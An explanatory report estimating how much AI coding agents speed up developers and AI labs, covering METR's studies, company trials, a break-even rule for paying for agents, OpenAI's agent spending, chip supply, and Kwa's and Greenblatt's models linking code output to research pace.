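METR (2026) gives an example in which an engineer splits an eight-hour day evenly between documents and pull requests, and the day's work is valued at the square root of documents times pull requests. Without AI, each document or pull request takes an hour, so the engineer produces four of each. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer produces four documents and eight pull requests. With AI, the original day's work would take six hours instead of eight, a speed-up of 1.33. The new day's work would have taken 12 hours without AI, a speed-up of 1.5. The value of a day's work rises from 4 to about 5.7, a factor of 1.41.

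METR's more extreme case starts with pull requests that take five hours each, which AI cuts to one.

| AI's effect on pull requests | Speed-up on old tasks | Gain in value | Speed-up on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as fast | 1.33× | 1.41× | 1.5× |
| Five times as fast | 1.67× | 2.24× | 3× |

The measures diverge as AI gets faster, so reports of speed are likely to become less informative as agents improve. METR uses the term "Cadillac tasks" for the extreme case, tasks that people take on only because AI has made them take so little effort. *Formal Uplift* describes how one of its two authors began building personal apps when Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one in a single attempt. AI had cut the work from months to minutes, but he had built almost no such apps before, which suggests they were never worth much to him.

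Researcher uplift counts useful output, so it is closer to the survey's estimate of value, 1.4 to 2 times, than to the threefold speed-up. But the estimate is self-reported, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported smaller gains than any other group. METR also examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

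Respondents also put their gain in March 2025 at 1.3 times. That is close to what the developers in METR's first trial believed at about the same time, when AI was slowing them down. The survey covered different people doing different work, so its respondents may have been right, but the similarity gives some reason to doubt their estimate. Their median forecast for March 2027 was 2.5 times.

### What companies got from agents

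Other researchers avoid self-reports by counting what developers produce, but they don't agree on what to count. In *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, Wittig and Mailach (2026) found 187 productivity-related measures in research on AI coding assistants. A typical study used about five.

Most of the large randomized trials at companies came before agents. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combines three of them, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of 10.3 percentage points, so the true effect could plausibly be between about 6% and 46%. The experiments ran in 2022 and 2023 (InfoQ, 2024), and the assistant only suggested code as people typed.

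A much newer trial, *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development* (Bennett and colleagues, 2026), randomized 6,806 employees of an Indian IT firm in August to work for a day with no AI, a weaker model, or a choice of models that included stronger ones. The researchers graded the code with hidden tests. The registration gives the design but no results. The researchers removed tasks that the strongest model could solve alone at the first attempt, so the trial will probably understate the gain on routine work.

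The best available evidence on agents is quasi-experimental, meaning that researchers built a comparison group afterward because the tools weren't assigned at random. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's rollout of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI. They looked at engineers who used either tool in the week of January 5, 2026, and predicted what those adopters would have produced without the tools from the output of engineers who never used them. Over the next 16 weeks, adopters merged (had accepted into the main code) 24% more pull requests than predicted, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain showed no clear sign of fading.

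Reassuringly, Murphy-Hill and colleagues found no effect when they pretended that the rollout had happened three months earlier. But the engineers chose whether to adopt the agents, and those who did so in the first week may have had more work coming up that was suited to agents. The researchers also work for Microsoft, which owns GitHub, and they say this may have shaped the study. On the other hand, Microsoft's engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is on top of any gain from those tools.

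Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, tracked 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks and compared each engineer's output across weeks. Engineers completed 40.5% more pull requests in the weeks when they used Copilot most than in weeks when they didn't use it, holding coding time constant. But engineers may use Copilot most when the work suits it, which could explain some of the difference even after controlling for coding time.

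The largest gain at a single company comes from a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, followed 802 of its developers for 28 months. Pull requests per active developer rose 2.09-fold, but part of that came from trends affecting the whole company. When the researchers compared changes in each developer's output with those of other developers in the same months, their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase. Two stricter methods gave increases of only about 14% and 18%, and the second was not statistically significant. The researchers argue that these methods wrongly attribute gains from growing use of AI to general changes over time. That is plausible, but the size of the effect remains quite uncertain.

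With the extra code, the number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. The share that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated review grew to cover most pull requests. The company didn't reverse a larger share of its changes afterwards, so there was no obvious collapse in quality, but this measure wouldn't capture slower damage to the code.

Studies of open-source projects give some reason to worry that AI coding tools cause problems that emerge over time. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) examines projects that adopted Cursor. Murphy-Hill and colleagues report that the early gain in those projects had disappeared by the third month. *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) found that adopting agents raised monthly commits (saved sets of code changes) by 36% in projects with no earlier AI tool. In projects that already had one, the rise was 3%, too small to distinguish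 from zero. Code complexity rose by 35% in the first group and 43% in the second, so future changes may take longer.

### From code to finished software

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) tracks the gains into later stages of production. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, it matches each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from one year earlier, because by 2026 many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

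Commits were 180% higher among developers who had adopted autocomplete, agents that work alongside a person, and agents that work alone. These developers also worked on 50% more projects and put out 30% more releases, which are packaged versions for people to use. Their lines of code rose about 17-fold, so a lab's line count could grow far more than its finished output. More new apps also appeared in several app marketplaces, but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't increase.

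Demirer and colleagues explain the shrinking gains by modeling each stage of production with a CES function. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and the human effort needed at the next, which makes the two strong complements. More code therefore helps less and less unless people can also review it, integrate it and decide what to release.

### What carries over to a lab

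All of these measurements end by spring 2026. Agents have improved quickly since then, and the labs use models they haven't released, so the speed-up on coding inside a lab is probably larger now than any of the company estimates. The slowdown METR measured in 2025 is almost no evidence about the current speed-up inside labs.

The speedup also depends on the kind of code. The company with the doubling target gained 44% in code projects started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, where the estimate wasn't statistically significant. Much research code is new and written for a single experiment, which should favor agents. The systems that run large training jobs are probably more like the big, mature projects in METR's first trial, so agents may save less time on them.

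Pull requests are a worse measure of productivity in research than in ordinary software. A company usually merges a change because it wants the feature, but a lab may merge code for an experiment that turns out to be uninformative. Cheap agents also tempt researchers to take on projects of little value, such as building a polished dashboard for data that nobody needed to explore.

AI research probably also sees large gains in code and smaller gains in finished work, since research projects depend on human decisions too. The 0.25 figure doesn't apply to research because it isn't an elasticity between research labor and compute. The flat use of new apps may reflect the market for apps more than conditions in research, because a lab can use a better training method without winning customers for it.

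Errors may do more harm in a lab than in a commercial product, because customers report many of a product's faults, while a researcher who gets a wrong but believable number may accept it and plan the next experiment around it. In *AI Agents and Prompt Engineering in Econometric Coding*, Galiani, López and Sosa (2026) tested agents on code for economic research. Compared with chatbots, agents removed almost all the failures in which a script crashed or left out results, but only about half of those in which it ran and returned a wrong number.

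## When is an agent cheaper than a researcher?

An agent that saves a researcher time can still be a poor use of money. The lab pays to run it and for the hours someone spends checking its output for believable but wrong numbers. That money could have gone towards another researcher or more experiments.

A lab gets the most progress from its budget by spending each extra dollar where it adds the most. Let M be the extra progress from one more unit of an input and P the price of that unit. The lab can't improve its budget by moving money around when

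M(researchers)/P(researchers) = M(agents)/P(agents) = M(experiments)/P(experiments)

If a dollar spent on agents adds more than a dollar spent on hiring, the lab should move money from hiring to agents. Each input has diminishing returns, so the gap narrows as it does so. Labs can't observe most of these quantities directly, so it is easier to start with a single task.

### Break-even for one task

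Suppose a researcher can either do a task by hand or give it to an agent and check the result. Let w be the cost of an hour of the researcher's time, h the hours the task takes by hand, v the hours of checking, p the chance that the agent succeeds, and c the cost of running the agent. Doing the task by hand costs wh. Delegating it costs c + wv whatever happens, plus another wh if the agent fails and the researcher has to do the task after all. The chance of failure is 1 − p, so delegating is cheaper on average if

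c + wv + (1 − p)wh < wh

Subtracting (1 − p)wh from both sides gives the break-even rule:

c + wv < pwh

The left side is what the lab pays to run the agent, and the right side is the value of the researcher's time that the agent saves on average, so the lab should pay at most w(ph − v).

The table applies this to OpenAI's success rates for agents working without human help, using the midpoint of each range of task lengths. The wage of $300 an hour and the checking times are illustrative.

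| Task and month (2026) | p | h | v | Most the agent is worth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours, March | 0.23 | 3 | 0.5 | $57 |
| 2–4 hours, October | 0.46 | 3 | 0.5 | $264 |
| 4–8 hours, March | 0.13 | 6 | 1 | −$66 |
| 4–8 hours, October | 0.35 | 6 | 1 | $330 |

On the shorter tasks, the success rate doubled but the agent's value rose more than fourfold, because the researcher spends half an hour checking either way. A free agent is worth using only if p is greater than v/h, which is about 17% in every row. The March rate on the longer tasks was 13%, so delegating them then would have wasted money even if the agent cost nothing to run. When agents are close to this threshold, a small improvement can make a task worth delegating.

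The rule ignores the useful work that failed attempts often produce and the damage from errors that get past the check. If each failure on a three-hour task in October still saved the researcher an hour, the agent's value would rise by $162, from $264 to $426. If instead a wrong result got past the check 3% of the time and wasted a $5,000 experiment, on top of the cost of redoing the task, the agent's value would fall by $150, from $264 to $114.

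The rule also assumes the task is worth doing by hand. If a dashboard is worth only $200 to the lab, then $200 should replace wh in the formula. An agent with a 46% chance of success would produce $92 of value on average, less than the $150 cost of half an hour's checking. The lab would do better to skip the dashboard, or at least to skip checking it.

The right value of w may be well above a researcher's pay. If a lab can't find enough good researchers, an hour of their time is worth whatever else they would have done with it. The agent's value is proportional to w, so at $600 an hour the October agent in the second row would be worth $528. A shortage of researchers makes agents more attractive, but it also makes checking more expensive, which gives labs a reason to check less.

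### What OpenAI's researchers spend

OpenAI values its researchers' use of agents at API prices, the list prices that outside developers pay to use its models in their own software. By mid-August 2026, the median researcher used more than $600 of agents a day and the top tenth used more than $7,000, OpenAI reported in September. By October the median had risen to $2,400, according to The Rundown AI. Udinmwen reports that top researchers were running up bills of $23,000 a day. ("Researcher" here covers everyone in the research organization, including managers and the people who build its infrastructure.)

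A fourfold rise in about two months fits Emberson's estimate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. The growth started well before August. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI researcher generated more than 50 times as many output tokens in June 2026 as in November 2025. The increase was 13-fold for the median employee in a legal role.

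The median understates the total bill because a minority of researchers spend much more than the rest. In August, a tenth of researchers spent at least $7,000 a day and another 40% spent at least $600. The average was therefore at least $940 a day, even if everyone else spent nothing.

Agents' running time less than doubled, from 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August to 5.7 per researcher per day in October, while the median bill rose fourfold. Researchers may have moved to more expensive models, or agents may have used more tokens per hour. Ordinary users may also have been catching up with the heaviest ones, which would raise the median faster than the average.

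Dividing $2,400 by 5.7 agent-workdays gives a rough cost of $420 per agent-workday, or $53 an hour. The true average is probably higher, since the $2,400 is a median and the 5.7 is an average. At this rate, an agent that ran for three hours on a three-hour task would cost about $160, well below the $264 it was worth in October but far above the $57 in March. Agents can take much more or less time than a person, so this is only a check that the numbers are in the right range.

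### Agents compared with labor costs

OpenAI now tracks agent usage relative to labor costs as one of the inputs to its research. At an illustrative wage of $300 an hour, a researcher costs $2,400 per eight-hour day, the same as the median researcher's agents cost per day in October. Over a year of 250 working days, each would cost $600,000. A lab paying list prices would have to decide whether agents help its researchers more than doubling the research staff would.

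OpenAI posed a hypothetical trade to 101 people, and the median respondent would give up 40% of their team to have frontier agents for three months, according to The Rundown AI. Assuming the people are also lost for three months, a team of ten would keep six. If the team is indifferent to the trade, those six get as much done with agents as ten would without them, so each does about 1.67 times as much. That is within the range of 1.4 to 2 times that METR found in its survey for the value of work with AI.

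The trade would still lose money at list prices. The four people cost $9,600 a day at the illustrative wage, while agents for the other six cost $14,400 if each uses the median amount. The lab would break even if its actual cost for agents were two-thirds of the list price, or if a researcher's time were worth $450 an hour.

This calculation depends heavily on the answer to a hypothetical question. Respondents may imagine losing their least productive colleagues, in which case the agents are worth less than 40% of the team's work. They also don't bear the cost of either option. But if the 40% cut were permanent, they would be valuing three months of agents far more highly.

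High spending doesn't prove that the agents are worth the money either. If researchers don't pay for agents out of their own budgets, they have no reason to consider c. They will delegate whenever it saves them time, that is, when p is greater than v/h. In March, they would have delegated three-hour tasks even if the agent cost far more than $57. Some of the $2,400 probably goes on work that costs the lab more than it saves, though labs may accept this for a while so that researchers learn what agents can do.

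### Why list prices aren't the lab's true cost

OpenAI doesn't pay its own list prices, which have to cover its profit and the cost of serving outside customers as well as the cost of running the model. An agent used inside the lab therefore probably costs less in cash than a customer would pay for it.

But when chips are scarce, cash isn't the only cost. Labs divide their computing power among research, training and inference, the three uses that Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers for five of the largest developers. An agent's true cost to the lab is its opportunity cost, the value of the best other use of its chips.

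Suppose a lab has a three-hour task in October and could use an agent that has a list price of $150 and is worth $264 to the lab. If the chips would have sat idle overnight, the agent costs little more than the electricity, and the lab should use it freely. If customers would have bought the capacity, the agent costs up to $150 in lost sales, which is still less than it is worth. But if the lab is so short of research compute that it values the chips at twice what customers would pay, the agent displaces experiments worth $300, and the researcher should do the task by hand.

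A lab could be right to ration its agents even while customers pay full price for the same model, or to use agents on tasks no customer would pay for if it has spare chips. The list price is a reasonable middle estimate of what an agent costs the lab, but the true cost could be far higher or lower.

Chips move quickly between uses. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI restricted work on its Astra model because early evidence suggested that the model might have critical hacking capabilities. In the following week, the GPUs allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of the fall. Researchers also told OpenAI that they were finding other uses for compute they could no longer use on restricted work. The episode shows that OpenAI's research chips have valuable alternative uses, but not how readily OpenAI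 moves chips between agents and experiments, because all of these chips stayed within training and experiments.

Using agents may also raise the opportunity cost of running them. In August 2026, the number of experiments per active experimenter at OpenAI was the highest in data going back to January 2025. The rise coincided with heavier use of agents, but OpenAI's available compute had also grown a lot. If agents help researchers prepare more experiments than the lab can run, each chip becomes more valuable for experiments and so more expensive to use for agents. The lab may then stop adding agents well before it runs out of tasks they could do.

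### Staff and compute in a lab's budget

Public figures on how labs divide their budgets are sparse and mostly old. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, according to the news outlet The Information. Salaries were therefore 41% of the combined total. Adding training compute, which Whitfill and Wu put at three times research compute, lowers that share to 15%. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model, which is between those two figures. The share depends mostly on which computing costs count as research.

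OpenAI's 2024 budget lets us estimate whether an extra dollar would have added more progress if spent on labor or on research compute. Suppose progress depends on labor to the power 0.55 and research compute to the power 0.45, as in the rough formula from Greenblatt that Kwa uses. Then 1% more labor would have cost $7 million and added about 0.55% to OpenAI's progress, while 1% more research compute would have cost $10 million and added about 0.45%. A dollar of labor would have bought about 1.7 times as much progress as a dollar of compute.

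Taken literally, this means OpenAI should have hired more people and bought fewer chips. But the exponents are a guess and could easily be wrong by enough to reverse the result. Salaries also leave out much of the cost of hiring quickly, since a lab has to find good researchers, outbid its rivals for them, and have existing staff train them. And a large buyer may get a discount on chips.

Agents largely avoid the costs of fast hiring. A lab with enough chips can start a thousand agents in an afternoon and stop them the next day. This could make agents worth buying even when their work is no cheaper per hour than a researcher's, particularly for a lab that has money and chips but can't recruit fast enough.

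There is even less information on pay. At the illustrative $600,000 a year, OpenAI's 2024 salary bill would have paid about 1,170 people. If the salary figure excludes shares, which many technology companies use to pay staff, the true cost of labor was higher and compute was a smaller part of the budget.

Compute spending has probably grown faster than staff costs since then. Cunningham and colleagues put headcount growth at frontier labs at two- to threefold a year up to 2025, while *Our latest work*, Epoch AI's running list of findings, puts the growth of Anthropic's compute spending at fourfold a year. If a lab started with OpenAI's 2024 split, kept pay per person constant, and increased its headcount 2.5-fold and its research compute spending fourfold every year, the share spent on people would fall from 41% to about a fifth after two years. Anthropic's figure may include compute for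 serving customers, so its research compute could be growing at a different rate. Pay per person could also have risen.

Agents have become a large expense. A lab with 1,000 researchers who each used $2,400 of agents a day would spend $600 million a year on agents at list prices, close to what OpenAI spent on all its salaries in 2024. At August's median usage, the lab would have spent about $150 million a year.

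### Have agents replaced hiring?

The headcount figures stop just before agents became important, so they don't show when an agent is cheaper than a researcher. The median OpenAI researcher made only modest use of agents at the start of 2026. Rapid hiring up to 2025 therefore mostly shows what labs did before they had a serious alternative.

OpenAI's *The work now within reach* describes agents as giving researchers more capacity to pursue promising ideas. Agents do replace human work in technical support, but the people who did that work haven't necessarily left. One team stopped holding office hours so it could work on other improvements to its systems.

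If agents make each researcher more productive, whether a lab needs fewer researchers depends on how much research it wants. Suppose agents let every researcher do 1.67 times as much work. A lab with 1,000 researchers and a fixed research plan could finish the plan with 600. A lab racing its competitors would be more likely to keep all 1,000 and get the work of 1,670. It might hire more, unless it has too little research compute to test the extra people's ideas.

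Agents can also replace people a lab would otherwise have hired. If a lab spends $600,000 a year on agents for one researcher instead of recruiting a second, no one loses a job, and headcount may still rise, but more slowly than it would have. Detecting this would require comparing actual hiring with how much the lab would have hired without agents. The available evidence is consistent with agents having so far supplemented OpenAI's research staff and replaced people mainly in support work, but it comes largely from OpenAI's own descriptions and can't rule out that agents have slowed hiring.

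### The supply of chips

How many agents labs can buy depends on how many chips they can get. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. At the current rate, it doubles every nine months. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence isn't statistically significant, and any slowdown may be temporary, lasting only until Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, arrives in volume.

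Supply from a single company can rise much faster. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPU chips, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, about 65% more than in the previous quarter. The newer chips are also more powerful, so the total computing power shipped doubled, to the equivalent of two million Nvidia H100s.

Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. A unit of computing capacity could therefore run about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If the cost of an experiment depends only on raw computing power, the cost of agent work fell by more than 40% relative to experiments over the year, which would push labs towards using more agents. The actual fall in relative cost is probably smaller, because reinforcement learning experiments also run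 models many times and so benefit from some of the same improvements.

Even 4.6-fold growth is slow compared with the growth in OpenAI's usage. If researchers' spending doubles every month, it grows 4.6-fold in a little over two months. OpenAI can sustain this for a while, because its researchers use only a small part of the world's chips and it can take capacity from other uses. But another year of monthly doubling would raise the median researcher's spending from $2,400 to almost $10 million a day. Long before then, the lab would have to turn down requests for agents or give up large amounts of research compute and customer revenue to run them.

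## How much more research does a lab get from more code?

A lab that spends heavily on agents soon has far more code. *When AI builds itself*, which Anthropic published in June 2026, reports an eightfold rise in merged code at the company. Thomas Kwa argued in July 2026 that this probably means each researcher gets more than twice as much done, though nobody thinks it means eight times as much research. His argument makes few assumptions about how research works, but it does assume that most of the code is useful.

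### Code and experiments at two labs

Anthropic's merged code per engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It began to rise in 2025, when Claude started running code itself instead of suggesting snippets for engineers to copy. According to Kwa, it reached 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025.

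OpenAI's November report lists both lines of code and experiments among the company's research outputs. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, reads the charts as showing a roughly eightfold rise in lines of code per contributor. But experiments per researcher had almost levelled off, even though researchers' use of agents had grown about tenfold since July.

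The difference has several possible explanations. OpenAI may not have the chips to run many more experiments, and it expects compute to matter more as other bottlenecks ease. Researchers may be running larger or better-designed experiments, which a simple count doesn't measure. Or much of the new code may have little to do with experiments.

These explanations affect different steps of Kwa's argument. He first estimates how much more each researcher gets done, then how much that speeds up a lab with limited compute. A glut of useless code would undermine the first estimate, while a shortage of chips matters only for the second.

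### From code to researcher uplift

Kwa divides a researcher's work into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. Let β be the share of time that went on coding before AI, M the growth in code output and U the researcher uplift. He assumes that AI doesn't help with the other work at all. Under Cobb-Douglas,

U = M^β

With β at 0.5 and M at 8, uplift is √8, or about 2.83.

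Kwa chose 0.5 because it is roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, but he is quite unsure. The choice matters a lot, because uplift would be exactly 2 if researchers used to spend only a third of their time coding and 4.3 if they spent 70%.

Cobb-Douglas is also just the case where σ is 1, so Kwa tries other values in a CES function. (Here σ is between two kinds of work that researchers do, and it may be very different from the σ between research labor and compute.)

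With a CES function, it matters that Anthropic measured how much code people produced and not how fast they produced it. If researchers cut their coding time in half and still produced eight times as much code, they must have been coding 16 times as fast. Let g be the coding speed-up. If researchers divide their time to get the most research done, then

M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Since M is known, each value of σ implies a coding speed-up, a new division of the working day and an uplift.

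| σ between coding and other work | Coding speed-up | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114× | 3.5% | 2.56× |
| 0.5 | 23.3× | 17% | 2.75× |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 8× | 50% | 2.83× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.91× |
| 3 | 4.2× | 95% | 3.07× |

In the row where σ is 0.5, researchers code 23.3 times as fast but spend only 17% of their time on it, about a third as much as before, so they produce eight times as much code. The time they free up goes to other work, which rises from 50% of the day to 83%, or 1.66 times as much. At this σ, the CES function gives the harmonic mean of the two increases, 8 and 1.66, which is 2.75.

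When σ is 2, code is a good substitute for other work, so researchers spend most of the day coding, and a speed-up of only 4.8 is enough to explain all the extra code. They do much less of everything else, but this reduces their research output only a little. Uplift is 2.91, almost the same as before.

### Why the answer barely changes

A higher σ has two effects on the estimate. Extra code becomes more valuable, which raises uplift. But the coding speed-up needed to explain the eightfold rise gets smaller, which lowers uplift. Kwa shows that for σ near 1, each unit of σ changes the natural logarithm of U by about

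β(1−β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M]

The bracket is zero when ln M is 2, or M is about 7.39. Anthropic's figure of 8 is close to this, so the bracket is only 0.08. With β at 0.5, raising σ by one unit then raises uplift by about 2%.

This is a coincidence, and it won't last if code output keeps growing. If output reached 30 times its old level, the same model would give an uplift of about 3.5 when σ is 0.5 and about 8.5 when σ is 2. Labs would then have to know σ to infer much about uplift from their code output.

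The data also seem to rule out very low values of σ. When σ is zero, coding and other work go together in fixed proportions. Suppose coding then becomes instant. A researcher who used to split the day evenly can now spend all of it on other work and do twice as much. That needs only twice as much code, so there is no reason to write more. In general, fixed proportions cap the growth in code at a factor of 1/(1−β), which is 2 when β is 0.5. Anthropic's growth was four times that.

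Kwa goes further and rejects any σ below 0.5, because he doubts that people at Anthropic code more than 23 times as fast or spend less than 17% of their time coding. Anthropic could check this by recording how its researchers spend their time. If they still spend about half of it coding, σ is close to 1.

This reasoning assumes that researchers only write code that is worth their time. Someone who already believes that coding and other work are strong complements could conclude from the same eightfold rise that much of the code is useless. We can't tell from records of code output which view is right.

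### High-stakes and low-stakes code

Agents probably speed up some coding tasks much more than others. A researcher can accept a plotting script after a glance at the plot, but has to check a change to a large training run carefully. Anthropic says that human code review has become a bottleneck, and an automated Claude reviewer now reads proposed changes before they merge. In a retrospective test, such a review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai.

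Kwa's second model therefore splits code into low-stakes and high-stakes code. He treats the two as complements, with σ at 0.5, and assumes that the speed-up on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speed-up on low-stakes code, so an eightfold speed-up on low-stakes code would go with a twofold speed-up on high-stakes code.

Suppose researchers used to divide their coding time evenly between low-stakes and high-stakes code. To produce eight times as much code in total, they must write low-stakes code 22.6 times as fast and high-stakes code 2.8 times as fast. Because high-stakes code is now the bottleneck, they shift time towards it and end up with about 12 times as much low-stakes code and 4 times as much high-stakes code. The combined value of their code rises 6.2-fold instead of eightfold. Coding is still half the job, so uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49.

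Kwa considers it plausible that low-stakes code took up anything from 30% to 90% of coding time before AI, which gives an uplift of 2.33 to 2.66. (The formula in his appendix uses the same number as a share of time and as a weight on output, and these agree only when the split is even. If it is a share of time throughout, the range is about 2.4 to 2.8, so his conclusion holds.)

Splitting the code lowers the estimate a little, and differences between people could lower it more. Anthropic's eightfold figure is an average over everyone who contributed code in the previous twelve months, and under Cobb-Douglas a big increase for a few people is worth less than a moderate increase for everyone. If half the contributors produced 15 times as much code and the other half produced the same amount as before, the average increase in code would still be eightfold, but the average uplift would be 2.4.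 If a tenth of them produced 71 times as much and everyone else stayed the same, the average uplift would be 1.7. The second case is extreme, particularly as Claude writes most of Anthropic's code, but use of agents at OpenAI is very uneven, so it would be surprising if everyone at Anthropic gained equally.

### Three ways the estimate could be too high

Kwa sees three plausible ways for the true uplift to be below 2.

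Claude may use more lines than a person would to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use it. Kwa's rough central estimate is 1.83. If Anthropic's code is inflated by that factor, the real increase is about 4.4-fold, and his model with two kinds of code gives an uplift of 1.84 to 2.08.

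The timing of the increase is some evidence that inflation isn't much greater than this. By the end of 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level, AI was probably already writing most of the code. Output then more than tripled in two quarters. Wordiness could explain that growth only if the newer models were much wordier than the older ones, and Kwa's impression is that they aren't. But he admits that people coding very fast may stop reading and trimming the code they merge.

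A lab could measure wordiness fairly easily by having a model delete every line that isn't needed for the code to work from samples of old and new code. Another option is to estimate hours of human work instead of counting lines. Epoch AI did this for 7,524 pull requests by asking three frontier models how many hours each pull request would have taken a person, then using the median estimate. This should be less sensitive to padding, but a dashboard that nobody needed would still score high if it would have taken a person many hours to build.

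That dashboard is an example of the second problem, barely useful code. Kwa's examples from METR include a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and a complete reworking of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Anthropic's staff also use Claude for work that wouldn't otherwise have happened. In April 2026, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of API errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years. The fixes were clearly useful to customers, but that doesn't show how much they helped research, and the eightfold figure doesn't separate research code from product code.

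The CES function already allows for some of this, because extra code has diminishing returns. Kwa also argues that such code must have some value. If an agent makes a tool 25 times faster to build, a sensible researcher will build it only if it is worth the time it now takes, so it must have at least 4% of the value of ordinary code that would take as long to write by hand. But 4% is so little that a lab could produce a lot of such code and see little benefit.

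The third problem is that researchers may spend too much time coding, because coding with agents can be fun and gives quick results, which planning an experiment rarely does. They may not notice they are doing this, since the developers in METR's 2025 trial believed AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

This is the most serious of the three, because the rest of the argument depends on people allocating their time well. Suppose σ is 0.5 and researchers code eight times as fast but still spend half the day on it out of habit. Uplift is then 1.78 instead of 2.75. With fixed proportions there would be no uplift, because the extra code would be useless and researchers would do no more of anything else. The eightfold rise rules out fixed proportions only if people stop writing code when it stops being useful.

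Nate Rush, a colleague of Kwa's at METR, suggests that AI code may be 1.5 times as wordy and that about half of what remains may have very little value. Together, these discounts would leave around 2.5 times as much useful code, and an uplift of about 1.6. Rush is also more worried than Kwa about which people Anthropic's average covers, and thinks no single metric is enough to understand what is going on at this stage.

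Kwa's central estimate is 2.5, and he gives reasons it could be higher or lower. If AI made the other half of the job 1.3 times as fast, the Cobb-Douglas estimate would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. The code figures make it hard to believe that agents have little effect on researchers at Anthropic. But Kwa's claim that uplift is probably above 2 seems too confident, because moderate amounts of padding and low-value work would be enough to bring it down to 1.6, and his own impression is that people at METR produce lots of barely useful code.

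### From researchers to the lab's pace

To get from researcher uplift to the lab's pace, Kwa uses the rule from Ryan Greenblatt, who explains it in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*:

R&D acceleration = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (growth in research compute)^0.45

With compute held constant, an uplift of 2.83 makes research 1.77 times as fast. Doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.52. Kwa thought in July that Anthropic could reach this within about a year, and that doing so would basically mean agents doing more than 90% of the coding.

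The exponents for labor and compute add up to 1 because Greenblatt assumes, reasonably, that a lab would progress twice as fast if its staff worked twice as fast and it had twice the research compute. He guessed the labor exponent of 0.55 rather than deriving it from data, and he regards anything from 0.3 to 0.7 as at least somewhat plausible.

| Exponent on labor | Pace with an uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double the pace |
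|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37× | 10.1× |
| 0.55 | 1.77× | 3.5× |
| 0.7 | 2.07× | 2.7× |

If Kwa's Cobb-Douglas estimate were right, Anthropic's research would already be going twice as fast. Under the estimate at the other end of the range, its researchers would need to become another three and a half times as productive to reach that speed. Greenblatt expects the rule to work only for increases of less than about 30-fold. Beyond that, it could fail badly if labor and compute are strong complements.

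The uplift in this rule is what Greenblatt calls serial labor acceleration. A serial uplift of 4 is as useful as having every employee work four times as fast at everything, including meetings. This is considerably more useful than having four times as many employees, who would have to divide up the work and keep each other informed. So the rule would give too high a figure if someone used a count of agents in place of uplift.

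Greenblatt's calculation has one more step, which Kwa leaves out. Better research isn't the only source of better models, because labs also use more compute in their training runs. Greenblatt attributes about two-thirds of AI progress to algorithms and a third to bigger training runs. Agents speed up only the first part, so

Acceleration of AI progress = ⅔ × (R&D acceleration) + ⅓

An uplift of 2.83 then speeds up overall progress about 1.5-fold, and doubling it takes an uplift of about 5.3.

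This step matters for judging whether Anthropic is close to the threshold in its safety policy, which concerns a doubling of the overall pace of its AI progress. In April, Anthropic said in the system card for Mythos Preview, the Claude model its staff were then using, that it was "well short" of such a doubling. That is consistent with an uplift of 2 or even 2.5, since Greenblatt's formula converts an uplift of 2.5 into an acceleration of about 1.4.

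### What Anthropic's staff say

Asking researchers how much AI helps them is much easier than running a trial, which METR (2026) considers very difficult to do accurately. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees on its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI.

Anthropic finds the claim plausible overall but expects the true uplift to be somewhat lower. It says many respondents may not have thought carefully about biases or exactly what the question meant, and it cites METR's finding that developers can overestimate their gains.

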